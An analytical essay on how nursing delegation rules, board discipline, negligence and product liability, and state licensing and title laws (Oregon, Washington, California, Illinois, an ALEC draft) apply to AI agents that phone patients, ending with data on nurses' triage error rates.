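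Many hospitals run software that scans vital signs and laboratory results and alerts the nurse to possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Unlike a pump, the software draws a conclusion about the patient. "Equipment" still describes it fairly well, because the nurse is caring for the same patient and has to assess him anyway. If he is shivering and confused, she must act on what she sees even if no alert has sounded.

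The fit is worse if hospital policy requires her to draw blood after every alert and only a physician may cancel the test, because she then carries out a decision that she did not make and cannot overrule.

The classification of the heart-failure call depends on what happens to the patient's answers. If a nurse reads every answer the same day, the agent is a spoken questionnaire, which is a kind of equipment. If the agent must transfer every patient who has gained three pounds or more, it resembles an aide with strict instructions, and the judgment about weight belongs to the clinician who wrote the rule. Even then, the agent has to interpret speech, since a patient who says "my slippers feel tight" may be reporting swelling.

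The agent might instead consider the four pounds alongside her cheerful tone and good night's sleep, and decide to end the call. That decision is an assessment, which a nurse could not have delegated to an aide, so calling the agent a delegatee does not make it lawful. Because no clinician saw the number, the agent can't be compared to a bathroom scale either, and the best remaining description is unlicensed practice.

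An AI agent on a nurse line can keep a patient from reaching the nurse he asked for. Receptionists have long screened calls in a similar way, using a list of symptoms, such as chest pain, for which they must put the caller through at once. If the list is sensible, they also put through callers they are unsure about. An agent that does the same, and handles only callers who want to move an appointment or ask about a bill, does little more than a switchboard operator. But if it decides that a caller's headache does not need a nurse, it has triaged him, and triage requires assessment.

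"Equipment" is therefore a fair description only where a licensed clinician sees the same patient, or the same data, in time to act.

### When no nurse chose the agent

A delegation also needs a delegator, and with these agents it is often hard to identify one. For example, a hospital signs a contract, its IT department connects the agent to the patient records, and every patient discharged with heart failure goes on the call list automatically. No nurse has considered an individual patient's case and decided that the agent should call.

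The hospital cannot be the delegator, because it has no nursing licence. The nurse on duty chose neither the task nor the patient. Treating her as the delegator would be convenient, because the agent transfers patients to her, but it would make her accountable for the outcome of someone else's decision.

The nurse leader who approved the agent is a better candidate because she holds a licence and made a decision. But she approved the task in general, not for this particular patient. A physician could order the calls, which in Texas might bring them under the medical board's rules, but a standing order for every discharged patient doesn't match the task to the individual patient either.

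The agent may therefore have no delegator, which weakens rules meant to protect nurses. *N.H. Admin. Code § Nur 404.06*, in a version marked to expire in April 2026, requires a nurse to report any attempt to coerce her into delegating. A nurse who can no longer supervise a delegated task must withdraw it and notify both the helper and the helper's supervisor. Suppose a nurse thinks she cannot supervise 400 automated calls a week and wants her patients off the list. If software cannot be a delegatee, the hospital can correctly answer that it has not coerced her into delegating, because she has delegated nothing.

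The usual remedy in WTCS's *3.4 Delegation*, doing the task herself, is no help, because she can't make 400 calls.

Dividing responsibility according to control would be fairer. The nurse on duty would answer for patients whom the agent transferred to her and for warnings that reached her screen. The nurse leader would answer for approving the agent on the evidence she had. The hospital would answer for calls that no nurse saw, because it chose the agent, could have tested it and can switch it off.

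### Article X of the Model Act

The regulators who revised the Model Act could have written something like this into it. At a forum during the 2025 annual meeting, the drafting committee reported 62 feedback surveys. Comments addressed what the new Article X on emerging technologies should contain and how to incorporate AI (NCSBN, 2025). The text sent to delegates in 2026 mentions AI only in its article on nursing schools, which may use it to supplement teaching.

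Under Article X, a nurse must be competent before "implementing emerging technology", a phrase that describes the nurse leader who approves an agent better than the nurse who starts a shift with it already running. Nurses are also "accountable for their practice", and their duty of competent care "remains even in instances of technological failure".

That rule is right for an outage. If the agent's servers go down on a Saturday with sixty patients still to call, a nurse who is responsible for those patients and knows about the outage must phone those at highest risk, or find someone who will, rather than wait until Monday.

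The rule is less clear about an agent that is running normally but gets the answer wrong. If "technological failure" includes a wrong output, and competent care includes every automated call, the nurse is accountable for a conversation she never heard. The words "their practice" support a narrower reading, in which she is accountable for her own nursing, including how she uses the agent, but not for what the agent does without her.

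The history of the sentence also favours the narrower reading. The sentence closely resembles a line in the 2015 code of ethics of the American Nurses Association (ANA). *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022), an ANA position statement, quotes the code as calling technologies "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". The code gives this as the reason nurses are accountable for their practice even when technology fails. Article X keeps the conclusion but omits the reason. An agent that phones patients and ends calls by itself has replaced the nurse on those calls, so the code's reason does not cover them.

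In its statement, the ANA also calls for regulation that holds developers morally accountable. Article X does not mention developers or employers, so the nurse is the only party with a stated duty.

### The objection that nurses cannot control the output

Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues write in *Regulating at the AI frontier* that nurses may have to answer for AI outputs they did not design, do not fully understand or have no authority to override. NCSBN's journal published the paper in 2025, the year before the delegates adopted Article X.

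The most serious part of this complaint is that the nurse lacks the authority to override the software, because without that authority she cannot prevent the harm. She also cannot prevent harm on a call she never hears. It matters much less that she did not design the software or cannot explain how it works. Nurses did not design the infusion pump either, and few could explain the chemistry behind a potassium test, yet patients can reasonably expect them to question a result that makes no sense.

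Galatzan and colleagues also warn that where state laws label health care AI "high-risk", a board might expect closer oversight from a nurse who uses it, even though she may not notice software built into the records system. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* cites research by Agaoglu and colleagues in which nurses were generally unsure who is ultimately responsible when AI is used in a decision. Their uncertainty is reasonable given the state of the rules.

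*Regulating at the AI frontier* searched state laws and bills up to 31 March 2025. It found bills to protect nurses' scope of practice or autonomy from AI pending in five states, and none had become law. The counts are rough, since the paper lists one Maryland bill as pending under one theme and as enacted under another. The paper shows that nurses could be held responsible for AI errors, but it cites no board decision or court ruling against a nurse over one.

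The main reply is that a nurse's duty does not protect patients if the nurse can pass it to a machine. If "the software told me to" were a defence, nurses would have less reason to check the software, and hospitals would have more reason to buy software that nobody checks. *Artificial intelligence in nursing practice*, guidance from Ontario's nursing regulator, CNO, states that nurses are ultimately responsible for their decisions. Santelli (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing Practice*, compares a dubious AI output to a dubious order, which a nurse has to question. A physician in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* thought it impossible to tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me."

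Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The reply is correct, but it shows only that some human must answer for the error, not that it must be the nurse. Santelli calls the nurse the last line of defence because she is at the patient's side, but when an agent phones a patient at home, nobody is at the patient's side. Nurses in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to check the system's decisions and step in when necessary, which they can do only if they see those decisions.

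The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Galatzan and colleagues agree that accountability should stay with the human practitioner rather than the algorithm. They want boards to distinguish a clinician's misjudgment from a system's failure, and to develop principles for "co-produced" decisions, made partly by software and partly by a person. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, another review, recommends that institutions not hold nurses *solely* accountable for a system's limitations.

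This position is better because patients gain nothing from a duty placed on someone who cannot carry it out. Article X is fair to a nurse who saw the output and could have acted on it, but reading it to cover calls she never saw would let the hospital blame her without making future calls any safer.

### After a patient is harmed

Suppose the patient tells the agent that she has gained four pounds and slept in her armchair because she could not breathe lying down. The agent ends the call, and the nurse's screen shows a green mark beside her name. Four days later she is in hospital with fluid in her lungs. She, or a regulator acting on a complaint, can try to hold someone responsible in several ways.

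#### Board discipline

Under the Model Act, a board can act against a nurse for unsafe practice, substandard care or unprofessional conduct. Its options range from issuing a letter of concern to revoking the nurse's licence. It can make the nurse pay for an evaluation of fitness to practise, and if the case ends in discipline, it can recover its legal and investigation costs.

The Act's reporting rules also focus on the nurse. Employers and liability insurers must report a nurse if they have reasonable cause to suspect her of a violation, and she must report malpractice claims against herself. The Act requires no one to report a faulty agent to the board. An investigation may start with the nurse simply because the board has a file on her and none on the software.

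The board should decide the case on what she saw. If her screen displayed "gained 4 lb, slept upright" and she clicked past it, she failed in ordinary nursing. If it showed only the green mark and the hospital had told her to rely on that mark, it is hard to identify anything she did wrong. The board would need the recording and the agent's logs to know which screen she saw. The Model Act lets it issue subpoenas in its investigations, although a vendor in another state might resist. Galatzan and colleagues suggest that boards could also use standard documentation of how a model performs, which would show whether the fault was already known.

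#### Negligence

To win damages for negligence, the patient must show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. Her claim against the nurse raises mostly the same questions as the board case. A claim against the hospital for its own conduct is more promising. She could ask whether it tested the agent on patients who describe breathlessness indirectly, whether anyone listened to a sample of calls, and who decided that a green mark needed no review.

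Causation would be the hardest thing to prove. A nurse who heard about the armchair would probably have arranged a change of diuretic or an urgent visit, and that might have kept the patient out of hospital. But many people with heart failure return to hospital soon after discharge even with good care, and the defendants would argue that this patient would have done so anyway.

#### Employer liability

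A patient can recover from the hospital more easily when the error is a human aide's, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence even if the employer itself was not at fault. If an aide had heard about the armchair and told nobody, the patient would need to prove only the aide's negligence.

An AI agent is not an employee, and courts do not ordinarily ask whether software was negligent. If no human employee was careless, the hospital is not automatically liable, and the patient must prove that the hospital itself was careless or that the product was defective. Either could require expensive experts. A court could instead treat the agent's errors as if an employee had made them. Until one does, replacing an aide with software may make it harder for an injured patient to be compensated for the same mistake.

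#### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings. In many states, the patient would have to show that a safer design was feasible. That looks easy to show here, because the vendor could have made the agent transfer every patient who reports sleeping upright.

She might first have to show that the agent is a product. American courts have often treated software and information as services, to which these rules do not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed against its maker. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the company was at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

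Drug and device makers often defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the clinician, who was supposed to pass the warning on or act on it. That defence is weaker for this agent than for a pump, because no clinician took part in the call.

#### Indemnity clauses

The contract between the hospital and the vendor may decide who finally pays. An indemnity clause requires one party to reimburse the other for certain claims, and a separate clause often caps the amount. Suppose the hospital settles with a patient for $600,000, and the vendor has agreed to indemnify the hospital up to one year's fees, or $150,000. The hospital then bears the other $450,000. If the hospital has instead agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may also have to cover claims against the vendor.

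Such clauses do not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but they affect safety. A vendor that can lose at most $150,000 has less reason to look for a rare, dangerous fault than one that could lose the full amount. The hospital then has more reason to look, but it may not have access to the model or to other customers' error reports.

The nurse has usually not signed the contract either. Her employer's insurance will often cover damages for negligence at work, but it may not pay for a lawyer to represent her before the board. A payment between the two companies would also not remove a board reprimand from her record.

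## What licensing and title laws say about AI doing nursing work

Licensing law is meant to keep people out of nursing until they have shown that they can do it, whereas lawsuits and board discipline come after something has gone wrong. For AI clinical agents, licensing law raises three separate questions: whether the software may use the title "nurse", whether it may do nursing work, and whether a hospital may use it in place of a nurse. The Oregon and Washington legislatures have answered the first question and left the other two open.

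Legislators have been active on AI but have seldom addressed nursing. In *2025 State Legislation End of Session Report*, a survey for the American Nurses Association, Peacher and Brown (2025) counted 217 AI bills in 2025, of which 31 became law. Of the enacted laws they describe, only Oregon's is specifically about nursing; most of the others cover insurers, mental health or disclosure. In *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), Manatt Health counted over 280 new health AI bills in the first half of 2026 and 29 signed laws.

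### Nursing titles

Oregon's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars a "nonhuman entity", expressly including an AI agent, from using eight titles or their abbreviations. The titles range from advanced practice registered nurse to certified nursing assistant. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The eight listed titles do not include "nurse" on its own. The bill originally covered the word, but the Senate's May 2025 amendments replaced it with the specific titles. Peacher and Brown still report "nurse" as banned. Under the amended text, a company could sell an "AI nurse" without using any of the eight titles.

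Washington's House Bill 2155, in force since 11 June 2026, protects the word "nurse", but supporters described it as doing much more. *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026), an article in the state nurses association's magazine, The Washington Nurse, reported that the law stops AI tools from suggesting that they provide "nursing services". It quoted Governor Bob Ferguson as saying that AI "cannot act as a licensed nurse or claim to be one".

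The second half of the governor's sentence is right, but the first half goes beyond the statute. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026) has a practice rule and a title rule for each type of nurse. For registered nurses, the practice rule makes it unlawful for "a person" to practise "unless that human person has been licensed". The title rule bars any other person "or any nonhuman entity" from using the titles, or any words or signs indicating that it is a registered nurse. The bill mentions nonhuman entities only in the title rule, and it never uses the phrase "nursing services". The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2155* (2026), written by legislative staff, likewise summarises the bill in one line as a ban on nonhuman entities using nursing titles.

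A board could argue that the words "human person" bar a company from practising nursing through software. If "a person" at the start of the practice rule includes a company, the company could never comply, because it can never be a licensed human. That reading is possible but strained. The legislature used "nonhuman entity" in the same subsection, and courts usually assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. The law therefore restricts how an agent is presented, while the older rules govern what it does.

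An AI agent that opens a call with "Hello, this is Nurse Ellie" breaks Washington law. It would comply with the title rule if it introduced itself as the hospital's automated assistant, even if it was then told that a heart-failure patient had slept in her armchair and ended the call. The patient would know she was talking to software and might ask for a nurse, but nobody would have checked whether the software was right to end the call.

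The nurses association knew it was asking for a modest law. The legislative session was short, and the association needed a bill that would cost the state almost nothing. Nobody testified against it, and it passed the House 87 to 8 and the Senate 46 to 2.

California's title law, AB 489, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is easier to enforce than Oregon's and Washington's. Those two states forbid a nonhuman entity to use a title but don't specify who is responsible if it does. A board could proceed against the vendor, but it would have to argue that a company is also a nonhuman entity. AB 489 makes California's existing title bans enforceable against any person or entity that "develops or deploys" the AI (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The bans apply to the AI's advertising and its "functionality", which would include what an agent tells a patient on the phone. AB 489 also bans any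 term implying that a licensed human is providing the care. Each use is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can seek a court order.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025), the bill's author wanted people to trust that a "nurse advice" line has a licensed human nurse on it. A hospital that still calls its service a "nurse line" after an AI agent starts answering the calls is therefore taking a risk. The committee also described an older California rule on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. In a phone call without human review, the agent must disclose at the start and end that it is AI, and the patient must be told how to reach a human.

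### Practising without a licence

Unlicensed practice is illegal whether or not a patient is deceived or injured. An aide who assesses patients on her own authority breaks the law even if she tells them all that she is an aide and every assessment is correct.

When an AI agent does nursing work, it is unclear who broke the law, because the ban on unlicensed practice applies to a "person" and software is not one. If a board accused the vendor or the hospital, they would reply that they supplied a tool and were no more practising nursing than a thermometer maker is. Unlicensed practice is also usually a crime, and courts often resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

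Medicine has the same difficulty. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) takes the position that only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine in the state, and that AI therefore may not diagnose or treat. This settles who can hold a medical licence but is less help in deciding whom to prosecute when software diagnoses someone anyway.

Nevada's wording is better, but it covers only mental health care. As Peacher and Brown describe AB 406, an AI provider may not offer a service that would be professional mental health care *if a person provided it*. A regulator can then ask whether a human who did what the agent did would need a licence, without having to settle whether software is a person. A human who heard about the armchair and decided that it could wait would need an RN's licence, so the same clause in a nurse practice act would forbid a company to offer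 that service through an AI agent.

Rhode Island instead put the duty on the professional. A law signed in June 2026 bars licensed professionals from using AI for independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). A nursing rule worded this way would not cover an agent that automatically calls every discharged patient, because no individual nurse chose to use it.

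Medical boards are further along than nursing boards in working out a joint approach to AI. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted recommendations on AI in clinical care in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced a workgroup on regulating AI in medical practice. *May 2026 Government Relations Update* (Parker, 2026) describes the workgroup as covering prescribing and other functions that may run with limited physician supervision. The workgroup may write model guidelines. Its scope is wider than that of Article X of NCSBN's Model Act, which covers only nurses who use a technology.

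### Using software in a nurse's place

California's AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, avoids the problem of the word "person" by regulating the employer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function. Without the second ban, a hospital might get around the delegation rules by having an aide who may not assess patients follow an AI's instructions on what to ask and what to conclude.

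The law exempts documentation and communication that need no professional judgment, such as reminders. An agent that tells a patient when to stop eating before a procedure is probably legal. So is one that asks a heart-failure patient three questions and passes every answer to a nurse, since an aide may do that under delegation. An agent that weighs the answers and ends the call risks violating the law if the board treats that decision as assessment.

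Much depends on the meaning of "independently", which the law does not define. If a nurse looks through a list of the day's completed calls each evening and sees only a green mark beside each one, the agent has made every decision alone, even though the hospital would say that a nurse reviewed the calls. A board that took the word seriously would ask whether she saw the patients' answers, and whether she saw them early enough to phone back.

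AB 1979 also relies on the older practice acts to determine which functions require a licence. It bans AI from those functions without listing them, so a vendor can still argue that a particular call falls outside nursing. The law does not name insurers, home care agencies or the companies that build the agents, and it sets no fine of its own. Where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice, the relevant board may seek an injunction, and boards keep their existing remedies.

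The California Hospital Association's letter *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that AI tools "are just that" and help clinicians do their work. If so, a ban on AI working independently should affect hospitals little. Hospitals were more likely worried about which uses of AI a board would prohibit, which is a reasonable concern given the bill's undefined word.

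On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575. According to CalMatters (2026), the bill would have declared that workers in direct patient care are free to use their professional judgment, and would have barred employers from retaliating. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom objected because the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss another part of the bill, which would have limited a defendant's ability to blame a clinician for failing to override the AI.

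The two decisions fit together badly. AB 1979 requires a hospital to take "reasonable steps" so that a nurse can exercise independent judgment when AI informs her care, but a nurse who overrides the system against her manager's wishes gets no new protection from punishment. Newsom's point about expertise has some force, but it supports giving the job to the nursing board rather than leaving the nurse without that protection.

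He also vetoed SB 903, a mental health bill that would have let AI score a questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He objected, among other things, to requiring professionals to directly approve routine screening determinations. The same practical dispute is behind most of these laws. Nurses' groups want a human to look at each result, but most of the money an agent saves comes from skipping human review of results that look routine.

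#### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered the most detailed proposal. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would have amended the state's practice act to forbid AI to provide nursing services in place of a registered nurse in direct patient care. It lists what AI could not do:

- nursing assessment, judgment and diagnosis
- writing or changing the care plan
- delegation decisions
- patient education that requires clinical judgment
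- evaluating how patients respond
- reading a patient's emotions for use in clinical decisions

AI could still produce risk scores for clinical decisions, or recommend triage, admission or discharge, provided that a nurse reviewed and approved the result.

The list is clearer than anything in AB 1979, but it contradicts itself on the point that matters most for phone agents. The act defines a "focused nursing assessment" to include deciding who needs to know about a finding and when to tell them. An agent makes that decision when it chooses whether to transfer a call. The assessment ban prohibits this entirely, while the triage clause allows it if a nurse approves. Under a strict reading of the ban, an agent would have to pass on everything it heard or follow a fixed rule written by a clinician.

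HB 4804 would also have kept nurses accountable for all nursing services and required them to document why they accepted or rejected "any output" from AI. That could mean hours of typing for a nurse who encounters eight kinds of AI in one shift, like the one in Wells and Park's fictional account. The bill would have let nurses refuse to use AI when patient safety required it and barred employers from retaliating against refusals made in good faith. Using AI in place of a nurse for a listed act would have been grounds for discipline.

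Employers would have had to keep records of how each system was validated, train nurses in its known failures, and let them see the data behind a recommendation. The state could have fined an employer for each day of non-compliance. This would have filled a gap, because usually a nursing board can discipline a nurse but has no power over her hospital.

None of this is law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804* (2026) shows that the committee hearing set for 27 March 2026 was cancelled and that the bill went back to the Rules Committee the same day. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as dead. A Senate bill with the same synopsis got as far as a committee on AI and social media in February.

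### Proposals to license the software

Other legislators would rather let AI do clinical work and regulate it directly. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 4080* (2026) takes a cautious approach, proposing a pilot programme with up to five vendors. Each vendor would need an agreement with an accredited nursing school, which would help evaluate and oversee the agent. The agents would do "nursing-adjacent" tasks, a term that excludes independently assessing or treating patients. Each applicant would also have to submit a plan for "obtaining licensure" of its agent, although no such licence exists. An advisory committee would recommend by July 2029 whether the state should create a registration or licensing system.

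Utah has gone further in practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for a company testing a product under agreed conditions. In January 2026 the state announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, whose software renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software worked alone. This resembles how an employer checks a new aide by observing a fixed number of attempts at each type of task.

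The *Clinical AI Services Act* sets out the most complete licensing scheme. It is a draft submitted for debate by a legislative member of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and private companies that publishes model bills. It is not ALEC policy unless the organisation's task force and board approve it. The draft sorts clinical AI into four tiers.

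| Tier | What the software does | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives information without suggesting a clinical action | Never |
| Advisory | Analyses a patient's data and suggests options to a clinician or patient, who decides | Only for critical or time-sensitive conditions, when people rely on it in place of clinical judgment |
| Supervised autonomous | Carries out a clinical action while a licensed human can intervene | Yes, except for preventive care without orders for a specific patient |
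| Fully autonomous | Diagnoses, treats, triages or prescribes without a human in each case | Always |

The heart-failure agent that ends calls by itself would be fully autonomous, because it triages. A vendor might move it down to the supervised tier by giving a nurse a button to interrupt calls. That tier's definition requires the human to keep "intervening ability" but doesn't specify how much the human must inspect, so a nurse with 400 calls on her screen could count as the supervisor of all of them. Under the Model Act, by contrast, a nurse who supervises an aide must inspect the aide's work from time to time.

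The licence would go to the company, which would need malpractice insurance, a physician as medical director, and background checks on anyone who owned at least a tenth of it. A new licensee would normally spend two years in a "sandbox", a trial period in which the state could limit where the agent works and how many patients it has. To get a full licence, the agent would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same field. The company would report harm to patients, including bad triage and failures to escalate, and the state could suspend the licence if the agent's performance declined.

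The draft weakens several of these serious conditions. If the state failed to decide on a complete application in time, usually 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the requirements. Nurses do not get a licence automatically when a board is slow. The sandbox's limits on places and patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients who had a severe condition or several chronic ones and were referred by a physician. Many heart-failure patients would qualify, and they are among those for whom a missed warning is most dangerous. The draft would also cap damages for pain and suffering during the sandbox, when the least is known about how the agent fails.

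Nursing regulators would have little say over licensed AI services. An official in the state's licensing division would license and discipline the services, advised by a nine-member board. Four members would be licensed clinicians, but none would have to be a nurse. Other licensing boards could not restrict the lawful use of a licensed AI service, though each would keep its authority over its own licensees' independent conduct. For example, a board of nursing could still discipline a nurse who ignored an on-screen warning, but it could not forbid hospitals from letting the agent assess patients.

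David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel made a related case about medicine in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that generative AI should be regulated more like a clinician than a device. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked whether it was time to license it. Both papers start from the problem that regulators designed device review for products with a narrow, stable function, while a language model can respond to almost anything a patient brings up.

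### What carries over from a nurse's licence

A nurse's licence serves at least four purposes. It shows that she passed an examination, identifies her, lets the board discipline her, and lets the board stop her from practising. Some of these purposes carry over to software better than others.

Nursing's exam requirement carries over to AI only in part. A board can infer a good deal from a nurse's exam result because she also finished nursing school, cared for patients under supervision, and has the ordinary sense to notice that a patient sounds frightened. A language model can do very well on the same questions without any of that background, so a board can infer less from its score. On the other hand, a regulator can test an agent on thousands of simulated calls, including rare emergencies that a student nurse may never meet. The ALEC draft sensibly calls for performance benchmarks instead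 of a written exam, though their value depends on how closely the test cases resemble real patients.

Identity is the hardest to transfer. Unlike a nurse, who is still the same person a month after her exam, an agent can change overnight when its vendor rewrites its instructions or the underlying model is replaced, and the evidence for the old version may no longer apply. The draft requires companies to keep an unalterable copy of every version for two years so that an investigator can replay a call. But it exempts components that the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. The saved copy of an agent built on another firm's model could therefore lack the model that generated its words.

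Discipline works on a company because a company can be fined and lose customers. Licensing the company would also help an injured patient. Under the draft, the company owes the patient a professional duty and must meet the standard of a reasonable human clinician, so the patient would no longer have to show that a human employee was careless. A licensing authority would also keep a record of the agent's reported failures, which boards of nursing don't have today.

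Software differs most from a nurse when a regulator suspends its licence. If a nurse is suspended, her colleagues can cover her shifts. Suspending an AI agent's licence protects every patient at once, but it also stops every call the agent makes in the state on the same day. Hospitals that no longer employ nurses to make those calls could not quickly find staff to take over, so a regulator might hesitate to act on worrying but uncertain evidence. The draft requires a plan for when a company shuts down or loses its licence, with patient data transferred within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to phone them.

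The best argument for licensing is that some patients currently get no call at all, and a strict ban would keep it that way. For them, a call from a tested agent that occasionally misses a warning sign may be better than none. The argument is much weaker where a hospital already has nurses phoning patients and wants to save on their wages. The draft's benchmark of human performance is right for that case, but the draft also presumes that AI services are authorised "unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". That presumption works against the benchmark because nobody yet has the data on a new agent.

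Calling this a licence to practise is also a little misleading. The scheme looks more like the certification of clinical laboratories, which must have a qualified director and pass regular tests on samples with known results. Certification does not give a laboratory the status of a nurse, so a state could certify agents in the same way, with inspections and the power to shut them down, and still require a nurse to make the assessments.

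### What device rules leave to the states

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but federal law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must give its recommendations to a health care professional, and it must let that professional review the basis for them so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

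In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on this exemption. The most notable change is that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

This helps a program that advises nurses but does little for an agent that advises patients, since a patient is not a health care professional. Whether an agent that fails the exemption is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. An agent that books appointments is not a device, while one intended to detect worsening heart failure and decide what should happen next probably is. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to describe their agents as non-diagnostic, regardless of what patients tell the agents.

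The ALEC draft treats clinical AI as a professional service, comparable to a test that a laboratory develops for its own use, in order to avoid much of this. The comparison has some support. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated such tests as devices, partly on the ground that they are services. But laboratory professionals carry out those tests, whereas a vendor can sell the same agent to hospitals in every state, which looks much more like selling a product. A state also cannot change the federal definition of a device by calling clinical AI a service, and by its own terms the draft authorises nothing that federal device law prohibits.

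The FDA reviews devices such as infusion pumps, but it does not license nurses or decide who must supervise whom. State law determines who may set a pump's rate. If the ADVOCATE programme produces an FDA-authorised heart-failure agent, each state will still have to decide whether a hospital may let it assess patients without a nurse. It is unsettled whether federal authorisation would override a state rule about which tasks need a nurse. A vendor could argue that it would, because federal law bars states from adding certain safety requirements for devices, and the Supreme Court has applied that bar to devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review.

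## How often nurses mis-triage patients, and how

The ALEC draft would license an AI agent only if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. For triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that standard is lower than it sounds because nurses often get it wrong. They may undertriage patients, rating them as less urgent than they are, or overtriage them, rating them as more urgent. The largest studies come from emergency departments, where a nurse sees the patient and records a rating that researchers can later compare with what happened. Studies of phone calls are smaller, but the work is closer to what AI agents do.

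### The Emergency Severity Index

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from the late 1990s on which level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse works through up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving treatment immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, he is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, he is level 2.
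3. How many types of resource will he need? None makes him level 5 and one makes him level 4. If he needs two or more, the nurse goes on to the last question.
4. Are his vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen level below 92%. If so, the nurse considers level 2. Otherwise he is level 3.

Nurses count resources by type, so three blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray are two. Tablets, crutches and simple wound care don't count. The nurse therefore answers the third question by predicting what a doctor will order.

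Suppose the heart-failure patient who slept in her armchair walks into an emergency department. She does not need a breathing tube, so she isn't level 1. The nurse might well call her high-risk and stop at level 2. Otherwise, the nurse checks her vital signs, because the patient will need at least blood tests and a chest X-ray. At 24 breaths a minute she is in the danger zone, but under the ESI the nurse only has to *consider* level 2.

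### How researchers decide that a rating was wrong

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, devised a way to check millions of triage ratings at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were. They then wrote rules that a computer could apply to each patient's record.

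| Nurse's rating | Undertriage if the patient later had | Overtriage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two types of resource and no critical treatment |
| Level 2 | A lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two types of resource |
| Level 3 | Any lifesaving or other critical treatment | Fewer than two types of resource |
| Level 4 | More than one type of resource, any treatment on the list, or admission to hospital | No resources |
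| Level 5 | Any resource, any treatment on the list, or admission to hospital | Not possible |

Clinicians who did not know the computer's classifications checked 200 records and agreed with the computer in 96% of cases. But like the computer, they had records that showed what happened to the patient after triage, while the nurse had only a few minutes, a set of vital signs and the patient's own account.

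This matters most for overtriage. Suppose two patients arrive with the same stomach pain and a nurse rates both level 3. One doctor orders a blood test and a scan, so the rating counts as correct. Another finds nothing worrying when she examines her patient and sends him home, so the same rating counts as overtriage. Sax and colleagues note that one emergency doctor can use twice as many resources as another.

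The method can also hide a mistake. A level 2 patient who goes onto a ventilator 50 minutes after arriving counts as undertriaged, but if he waits too long and goes onto it after 70 minutes, the nurse's rating counts as correct.

Earlier studies of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) found mis-triage in 12% to 45% of visits, depending on how they defined it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports undertriage rates for AI that also vary widely, from 2% to 17.2%.

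### What the Kaiser studies found in adults

Sax and colleagues applied their rules to 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. Nurses had mis-triaged 32.2% of the visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3% (about 176,000). The hospitals all used version 4 of the ESI, so the results may not hold for version 5, which came out in 2023 with clearer guidance on levels 1 and 2.

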